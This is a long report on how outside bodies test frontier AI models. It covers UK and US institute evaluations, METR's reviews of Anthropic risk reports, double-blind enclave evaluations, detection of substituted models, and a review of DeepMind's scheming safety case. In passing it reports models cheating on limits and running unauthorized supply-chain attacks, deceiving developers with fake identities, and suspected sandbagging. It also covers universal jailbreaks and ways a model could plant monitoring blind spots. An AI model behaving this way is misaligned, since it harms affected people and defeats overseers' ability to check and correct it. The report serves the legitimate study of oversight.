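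A second tester found the same kind of misconduct but ranked the models differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five models 475 times each on hacking tasks with set limits, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Sol broke the limits in 12.6% of runs, less often than the older GPT-5.4, at 14.1%. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 7.8%. METR notes that prompts and task wording can influence how much a model cheats, so both testers' rates for Sol may depend partly on how they set up their tests.

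In September 2026, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 through an online interface. It asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR used five tasks for its capability tests and did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds. METR drafted a summary, gave Anthropic the chance to edit it, and approved the final text.

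Anthropic reported in the system card that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this. Six weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much deeper access. According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. The two findings concern slightly different things, so the second doesn't refute the first. But the earlier external test, which had ten days with one model, could not have revealed much about how fast the whole company was moving.

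### What the UK institute found

AISI's test of GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 is the clearest recent case of an outsider correcting a developer. The model passed an average of 71.4% of expert-level hacking tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the general public, but OpenAI planned to sell GPT-5.5 widely and rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests. The news site The Decoder reported that AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged.

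OpenAI updated the safeguards several times in response, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. OpenAI said its own external red-teaming had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked. OpenAI did use outsiders for its final check, but not the team that had found the vulnerability.

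AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack software outside the permitted scope without being asked. The model had its cyber filters switched off and was doing a security test in a simulated environment. Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. It created fake identities to deceive developers and argued from fake accounts against accurate security reviews, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated.

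When AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly which parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks. AISI advised that safeguards might also need to include sandboxing (running the model in an isolated environment) and monitoring. AISI had tested the model before release, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on the institute's alignment tests, but AISI published these figures on September 28, after the model's release. Help Net Security's account mentions no change that OpenAI made because of them.

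AISI's hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker. The institute spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. To succeed, a model had to obtain the hash (a scrambled form) of the administrator's password for the research part of the network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

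AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the safeguards were off, so the results don't describe the public product. The network also had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But three models were tested on the same network, and only the newer two got through. The public versions of both were already available when AISI published its results in December. The visible effect was that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to revisit their risk assessments.

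### The US centre, and who gets to test

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with frontier developers to evaluate models before and after release, according to its parent body, NIST. Some of its published work covers Chinese models that were already out. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025. CAISI makes these comparisons by adapting a method from exam marking that estimates each model's ability from its results across many benchmarks. A joint test with AISI found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading closed US models on hacking. These results show the public how far behind the frontier a model is, but they provide little evidence about whether an American developer tested its own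 model well.

Government testing can affect a release without a public report. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request, so that it could be evaluated for safety before general release. The same month, the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after its launch, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak. Anthropic withdrew the model, built a system to detect such attempts and restored access on July 1, as described in the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, but an outsider found it only after the model had reached the public.

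Britain's institute has lost some of its early access to models. Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before release, and the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol from it until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*. The institute is hard to replace at short notice because it can find a universal jailbreak in six hours. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names the evaluators METR and Frontier Design among the outside testers.

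### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own models, a result against its commercial interest. It also found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated requests to plan terrorist attacks and design bioweapons. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in a test for false statements, and that some jailbreaks worked better on them than on OpenAI's models. These details come from The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

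A rival has the skill to run a demanding test and a motive to find faults, but it may also set up the test in a way that favors its own models. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, Anthropic admitted that its setup might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models on tasks with external tools. Both companies stressed that the scenarios were artificial. The exchange added to what each company had learned from testing its own models, but those models were already on sale, so the results could not inform the decision to release them.

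### What limits these tests, and what evaluators do about it

Short access makes it easy to underestimate a model. AISI found that letting an agent use more computing power changes its measured ability and how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving. A tester with a few days of access may not have time to run tests with that much computing power. AISI has built a tool, optstop, that ends a test once the estimate is stable and continues where uncertainty is high. This makes better use of limited time, but it can't help if the developer changes the safeguards after the tester's access ends.

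Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a particular problem for outsiders because their test environments can reveal who is running the test. AISI placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of the Astra supply-chain test, and this awareness could bias the results in either direction.

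Evaluators try to estimate how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by reading transcripts, comparing the behaviour with real incidents and changing details of the scenario to see whether the result changes. These methods don't establish what the model would do in a situation it believed was real. METR thought awareness might have weakened Anthropic's own alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and noted minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. Refusals also limit what a test can show, because a model that won't do a task provides little evidence about whether it would sabotage it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four models, but a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to engage with the research.

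Test results also only weakly predict performance in real use. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most benchmarks use self-contained tasks with answers that are easy to check, whereas real work involves other people and changing goals. Even within the test, the uncertainty is large. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's tasks for Opus 5.5 included a competition to train a small language model under constraints and a set of conceptual arguments, which are closer to what researchers do. Two months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

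More realistic tests have their own dangers. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations.

Even a good test may come too late, because a developer can use a model internally before outsiders finish testing it. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public release is not an adequate way to manage AI risk, since models can be dangerous before they are released. The Future of Life Institute found that outsiders completed their safety tests of GPT-5 only after OpenAI had deployed the model broadly inside the company.

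## Can a model be tested when both the model and the test must stay secret?

A secret test question loses much of its value once the developer has seen it. An evaluator that queries a model through the developer's online interface sends the developer every question in plain text, and the questions may end up in the next model's training data. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but the developer would have to hand over the weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of frontier weights to keep a benchmark secret.

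Test questions can leak into training data even when no one means to cheat. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues as strong evidence that benchmark data had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models. They also cite later work in which leaked questions inflated scores, especially for larger models. A model trained on the questions from a refusal test could learn to refuse those requests but still comply with similar ones. Even if a developer agrees not to store the queries, the evaluator can't easily check that the developer kept that promise.

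Secrecy also makes it harder to know which model the evaluator tested. Suppose the company behind Larch, the invented model from earlier, supplied a more cautious version for the test. Even if the questions stayed secret, the evaluator would learn nothing about the version customers use.

### How a chip can vouch for software

A secure enclave can hide data even from the machine's owner because the protection is built into the chip. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key that encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, then destroys the key when the enclave stops.

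Hardware attestation is a signed statement from a chip about which code it is running. As the software loads, each layer computes a hash of the next layer's code. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes at all. The chip signs the list of hashes, and an outsider compares it with the hashes of the software they expect, sending data only if the two lists match. A hash doesn't show what the software does, so the outsider, or someone they trust, also needs the source code to rebuild the software and confirm that it produces the same hash.

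An enclave protects one customer from a dishonest cloud company. A secret test has two customers, the developer and the evaluator, who don't trust each other, and each brings code that the other may not read in full. Trask and colleagues' solution lets each side black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can then approve code it can't read, because that code can't leak the test questions.

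### The pilot of August 2026

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the evaluation, which tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest model in a family that Google had released the year before. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by Miles Brundage, ran the first test. Its prompts came from MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium, which had held them in reserve so that no model had ever processed them. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran the second test, using its own private prompts for eliciting content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied PySyft,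 the software that coordinated both tests.

The procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator prepares the prompts and the test code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives that party the power to switch it off, but no other privilege.
3. Each party asks the enclave for its attestation and checks it.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, either party can upload a fake version of its model or test, which the other uses to write and debug its own code.
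5. Each party uploads its secret material and its code, with parts blacked out if necessary.
6. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it. A tool called syft-restrict confirms that the hidden parts use only functions on the agreed list.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to whichever party they chose beforehand.

In the pilot, the enclave was a virtual machine on Google's cloud with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 graphics chip. Through attestation, AVERI could confirm which software stack was running there before any prompts went in, but not what all of Google's code did. Rebuilding Gemini entirely from open-source components would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI could not inspect some of the proprietary code, and syft-restrict could not verify it either. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement.

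The weights and prompts travelled to the enclave over encrypted connections and stayed encrypted in its memory. AVERI also encrypted the prompts and Gemini's responses, and only AVERI could decrypt the responses, which its staff graded. AVERI never saw the weights, and Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. MINT Research's account of the pilot says Google received a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The partners published the method, showing that such a test is possible, but did not publish a safety score or any other results for Gemini.

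This arrangement makes the grader hard to challenge. In an ordinary test, a developer that disagrees with a grade can look at the response and argue. Here Google could not check AVERI's grading. It also could not see exactly which requests had produced bad answers, so it could not train the model to refuse them. AVERI could reveal a few examples to settle a dispute, but it could not safely reuse those prompts.

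The joint report gives no running time or cost for the pilot. AVERI took no payment for the work. The report puts the enclave's computing overhead below 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia. The only published timing is in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, which describes a smaller trial that Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues ran in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). In place of secret material, they used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Negotiating over real secrets takes longer, and after the 2026 pilot Trask and colleagues still considered legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck.

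### What the two sides still had to trust

An enclave reduces the number of parties that an evaluator has to trust, but the evaluator must still trust some, starting with the chip makers. If a chip's secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles its certification keys, an attestation proves nothing. The lowest layers of the chip's software are closed, so outsiders can't rebuild them. Researchers have also broken enclaves. *Attestable Audits*, a 2025 design by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues for a similar kind of test, lists side-channel leaks, active attacks and tricks with memory addresses. The design lets the parties withdraw trust from a version of the software once someone finds a security flaw in it.

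The guarantee holds as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together against the user. In this pilot, the cloud company was Google, which was also the developer that was not supposed to see the prompts. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders could read the source code of the enclave's operating system but could not reproduce the exact builds, because building them requires private signing keys. For these reasons, and because the Gemini code was uninspected, AVERI's confidence rested partly on Google's good faith. The prompts were still much better protected than if AVERI had typed them into the ordinary interface, where Google would have received them. Using an independent cloud company and an independent verification service would remove part of this weakness.

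Another option is to have a neutral host run the tests. In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST launched a programme in which some participants submit models, others submit test data, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Both sides must trust NIST. The first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, and participation is voluntary for developers.

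Model size is a practical obstacle for enclaves. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on one graphics chip, but the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues name encrypted clusters of such chips as the next milestone. The team behind the 2024 trial pointed out that clusters create a new risk, because the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model.

### What a sealed test leaves out

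Because both sides approve the code before it runs, the design suits a fixed list of prompts. A red-teamer reads each reply before deciding what to try next, so the experts at the UK institute who broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours could not have written down all their attempts in advance. In principle, the two sides could approve a program that lets an expert converse with the model, but the pilot didn't include one. Testing an AI agent would be harder still. An enclave blocks outside connections, so the websites or computer networks that the agent works on would have to fit inside it.

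Some white-box testing may be possible. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave hosting, describes a design by Pour Demain that lets evaluators record and steer a model's activations without removing the weights from the enclave. Pour Demain measured an overhead of 33 to 38%. That is acceptable for an audit, but developers must be willing to reveal any additional information that evaluators are allowed to read out of the enclave.

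AVERI's test covered only the model, so it could not have revealed how Google behaves, such as whether the company had run a similar test earlier and ignored the result.

### Is the tested model the one on sale?

Attestation in the pilot covered the software, and none of the seven steps compared the weights in the enclave with those behind Google's public service. There is no sign that Google supplied a different model, but the pilot's design would not have revealed a substitution.

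Schnabl and colleagues would close this gap by running the public service in an enclave too. The audit produces a signed record of the model it tested, and a customer's software can check that the service is running that model. They built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which have no graphics chips. *Attestable Audits* notes that the design could extend to chips such as the H100 for larger models, but that using several of them together was not supported. A developer would also have to move its whole service into enclaves, a far bigger commitment than a single test.

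A cheaper method is to compare outputs statistically. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, applies this to companies that sell access to a named model but secretly answer some requests with a cheaper one. The auditor sends ordinary prompts and uses its own copy of the named model to calculate how unlikely each reply is. Honest companies use different settings, which can make all the replies somewhat more or less likely, so the method first adjusts for any shift across the whole batch. It then counts the replies that are still unusually unlikely and flags the company if there are more than an honest company's settings would explain.

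The researchers tried this on 26 honest services, each offering one of two models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. They then simulated dishonest services by mixing in real replies from other models. When a substitute model answered a tenth of 200 requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The requests cost less than $0.16. Two earlier methods, adjusted to tolerate the same honest settings, detected no substitutions in the main comparison.

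The method failed when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with default settings. It never caught a 10% substitution, even with 400 requests, and it caught a 25% substitution only 7% of the time. This matters for safety testing because a developer that wanted to mislead an evaluator would probably use a close relative of the real model, such as a version with extra safety training. The auditor also needs the weights, which outsiders don't have for closed models. An auditor could feed the public service's replies into an enclave that holds the weights and score them there, though *API-TAIL* doesn't test this.

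Cryptographic proofs give a much stronger guarantee. The developer publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. It then attaches a mathematical proof to a reply, showing that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights. These proofs have been slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper proposes a much faster check, which takes about 12 milliseconds to verify. It is faster because it reveals only the values along a path through the network, so one check can miss a change elsewhere.

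Full proofs now work for larger models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a run of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) through the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens, and costs about 6 cents for a request of this length. An auditor could afford that for a sample of replies, but a company could hardly do it for every customer. Sable is meant for models whose weights are already public, because its proofs leak information and about 20,000 of them would reveal secret weights.

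Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg describes as concurrent work, hides the weights. Anthropic demonstrated it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. On one H100, FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second, in passages of 1,024 tokens. By default, however, each proof checks only one token, the one most likely to follow the passage. FlashProve also doesn't check the random choices a model usually makes when picking words.

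Both systems prove statements about a version of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary calculations on graphics chips can give slightly different results from one run to the next. The conversion changes the model a little. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 chose the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time on a standard set of texts. The proofs would apply to what customers get only if the developer sold the converted version. Evaluators would also have to test that version, under the same commitment. Otherwise, the proof would show that the public's replies came from a model that nobody outside the company had examined.

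## How do reviewers test a developer's argument that its model is safe?

A developer has to argue from its test scores to the conclusion that its model is safe, because even a score that everyone trusts does not show this by itself. An outsider can examine that argument without rerunning any tests. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues did this in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026), working almost entirely from published documents. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025 and has seen a good deal of non-public material.

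### DeepMind's argument

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published its safety case to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that the model lacks two abilities it would need to scheme. The first is stealth, the ability to act without overseers noticing. The second is situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, and its ability to use that knowledge. DeepMind did not try to prove that the model has good aims, which would be much harder.

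| Claim | Support that DeepMind offered |
|---|---|
| A misaligned model needs at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm | "Expert consensus", with two papers on why it is necessary |
| It also needs the stealth of the most skilled humans, because ordinary oversight already stops everyone else | "Threat modelling and examples" |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have that much stealth | Five tests, with human results for comparison |
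| Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have basic situational awareness | Eleven tests |

If severe harm requires both abilities, DeepMind needs only one of the last two claims to be true, because a model missing either ability could not cause it. But if a model could cause severe harm with either ability alone, DeepMind would have to show that Gemini lacks both.

### What the reviewers could not find

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and attacking safety arguments that Bloomfield helped develop. Reviewers using it look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. The case is incomplete until its authors have answered each defeater or explained why the remaining risk is acceptable. The six first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they wouldn't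 influence one another. Those first lists already included many of the faults they reported in their final paper.

The reviewers first tried to work out what decision the safety case supported, but couldn't tell. DeepMind cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests it played a part in the release. But in its safety framework of September 2025, DeepMind described its approach to misalignment as exploratory, so the case may have been only a research exercise. The reviewers held it to the standard for a deployment decision, a harsher standard than a research paper would deserve.

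DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and in another paper it left the threshold for society to decide. The reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android and Search. DeepMind also hadn't specified whether its claim covered only the language model or also the tools, memory and monitoring around it. The reviewers wrote their own description of a realistic deployment with 11 components, of which DeepMind had tested only the language model.

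DeepMind's headline claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but its argument covered only harm through scheming. Mary Phuong of DeepMind clarified this claim before the review began. The reviewers understood the claim to be intentionally broad, because DeepMind assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft, but the published review contains no reply to the objections.

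DeepMind expected its argument to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers pointed out that DeepMind would spend those months making its models better at planning and understanding people. These skills make a model more useful but also better at stealth. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state in advance what new results would invalidate the argument.

### Other routes to severe harm

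The reviewers then worked out for themselves how a model inside Google could cause severe harm. A misaligned model that helps write monitoring software might plant small blind spots for a more capable successor to exploit months later. Employees might hand so much work to a well-behaved model that they no longer understand their own systems. A model might combine harmless-looking steps, such as reading files and changing settings, until it had access that nobody meant to give it. An employee might also make a mistake, such as running a test with a privileged account and an open internet connection. The reviewers thought such a mistake moderately plausible without further safeguards. Three months later, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, which also began in a test environment.

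DeepMind could narrow its claim to exclude the routes that involve no scheming. The series of harmless-looking steps is harder to exclude because it is a form of scheming, and the model's surroundings make up for some of the ability it lacks. Prompts and stored memory can reveal where the model is running, and splitting a plan into small steps helps hide the plan. A model could therefore scheme with less ability than DeepMind tested for.

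The reviewers also searched for counter-examples to the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and found disasters that required no stealth. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

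The CrowdStrike incident refutes the premise as DeepMind worded it. The Knight Capital loss was less than half the $1 billion threshold in the reviewers' definition, so it isn't a counterexample, at least by that definition. Both incidents were accidents, and DeepMind could reply that it meant deliberate sabotage. But if a bad update can get past ordinary checks by accident, a saboteur could submit one that looks like an accident. That takes some concealment, though probably not the skill of the best human deceivers.

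The reviewers found that DeepMind had supported the premise with only a short comparison between AI systems and human employees, and had given no threat modelling or worked examples. The claim of expert consensus on situational awareness was also weak. One of the two papers DeepMind cited also describes alignment failures that require no situational awareness.

### How much the test results prove

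Two of the reviewers weighed the test results by asking how much more likely each result would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model without stealth fails a test 95% of the time and a model with stealth fails it 20% of the time. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks stealth by 4.75. But if a model with stealth would deliberately fail 90% of the time, a failure multiplies the odds by only 1.06, so it provides almost no evidence. The reviewers gave their judgements in words because they considered such probabilities too subjective to publish. The tests also overlap, so the reviewers could not simply multiply the results together.

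Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the useful evidence. One measured whether the model could find an opening for subversion and remove the traces afterwards, and the other whether it could phrase prohibited content so that a monitor would miss it. Gemini did poorly on both. Another test gave weak evidence of stealth ability, since models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection, but the reviewers thought it measured persuasion more than stealth. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests checked much the same thing, whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests among the 11.

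The reviewers concluded that, for both abilities, the results moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the skills those tasks require, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use.

### Which objections damage the conclusion

DeepMind could answer many of the objections by narrowing its conclusion. It could define severe harm, name the deployment, limit the headline claim to scheming and set an expiry date. The argument would then cover less, but its logic would be intact. DeepMind could also fix the format problems the reviewers raised, such as evidence attached to a claim with no explanation of why it supports the claim.

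Rewording the oversight premise wouldn't answer the objection to it. DeepMind used that premise to set its limit for stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. Without it, nobody knows how much stealth is too much, and a low score on a stealth test can't rule out severe harm. The argument also fails if a model needs only one of the two abilities.

The other serious problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. DeepMind listed this as a limitation but took no measures against it. A model with enough awareness to scheme would have a reason to fail a test of that awareness, so failure alone doesn't show that the model lacks it.

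The reviewers deliberately looked for flaws in DeepMind's argument, and they claim only that its conclusion doesn't follow from its evidence. Their findings don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. No developer could meet some of their standards. For example, they note that engineers usually have to show failure rates of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, a rate that no known method can establish through black-box testing alone. They acknowledge that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field, and they praise DeepMind for being unusually explicit about its reasoning.

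### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Anthropic wrote this report, its first of the kind, as practice for obligations it might take on later. Anthropic answered METR's questions about the report and released it with an internal review and METR's review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the first of five reviews of Anthropic's reports up to November 2026.

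| Date of review | Subject | Unpublished material METR saw | METR's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, written answers, staff interviews | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Five withheld passages, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Evidence generally clear, some analysis missing |
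| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Survey questions, summaries of follow-up conversations, some internal monitoring results | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Internal version of the report | Risk low, methodology questioned |
| November 2026 | Automated research by the models of July 2026 | Private version of the report, extensive internal data | Risk low, but a warning threshold plausibly crossed |

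Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low. In May, METR accepted this conclusion but rejected Anthropic's reasons for it. Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would therefore have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

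Five of the 16 participants at first gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it objected that questioning only the people with worrying answers could bias the result. The survey's wording might also have biased it, since one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

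METR also found a gap in the developer's reasoning. Ruling out full automation isn't enough, because progress could still accelerate dangerously if AI ran all the experiments and humans only chose the direction of research.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic could not have considered those months of public use when it decided to release the model.

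METR published the May review in two versions. The original covers the report as it stood on April 27, and the updated version covers the report as METR expected Anthropic to revise it. METR dropped two objections from the updated version. The more serious was that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic should have reported that 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. The other was that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when it described the software improvements. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original. METR reaches the same verdict in both versions, because neither correction fixes the problems with the survey. The March review also has two versions, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report it covers as well.

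By August, Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated AI research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the new threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough for Anthropic to make two years of progress in one. The change addresses METR's objection about partial automation, though Anthropic may have had other reasons for it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review as relatively lightweight. The argument they reviewed has eight main claims. DeepMind's argument rested only on its model's inability, but Anthropic also argued that hidden misalignment is unlikely and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

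Reviewers can share a developer's mistakes. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, considers current alignment assessments less reliable than developers claim, partly because models probably recognize the tests and could underperform on purpose. It notes that METR's Frontier Risk Report also relies on such assessments, though with less confidence than the companies do.

In November, METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the threshold. The disagreement affects what Anthropic has to do because the company plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer internal monitoring in place by the time it reaches the threshold, according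 to 80,000 Hours.

Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning on this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for a companion assessment. Anthropic explained that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic had redacted nothing from the May and October reviews, which drew on less sensitive material, although it had the right to veto both.

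### Reviewing the method early

METR has also reviewed the method OpenAI used in an experiment that retrained gpt-oss to imitate an attacker. According to METR's *Updates*, METR published its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up in a summary dated October 23, 2025. OpenAI had asked for outside advice early enough to act on it. Barrett and colleagues could not advise DeepMind that early, because DeepMind had already run and published its tests.

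### What a developer has to disclose

METR learned in private correspondence that one employee had never answered the survey question. Nobody reading only the public report could have discovered this. To make a review possible, Barrett and colleagues want developers to provide at least the following:

- the decision that the argument supports, or a statement that it is only research
- the exact model version, the software around it, who will use it, and with what permissions and oversight
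- each claim, the evidence for it, and the reasoning that connects them
- the full design of each test, including prompts, tools, pass marks and the reasons for them, human comparison groups, and any measures against sandbagging
- the hazards the developer considered, the risk that remains, and why it is acceptable
- unanswered objections, the weakest parts of the argument, and the findings or changes to the model that would invalidate it

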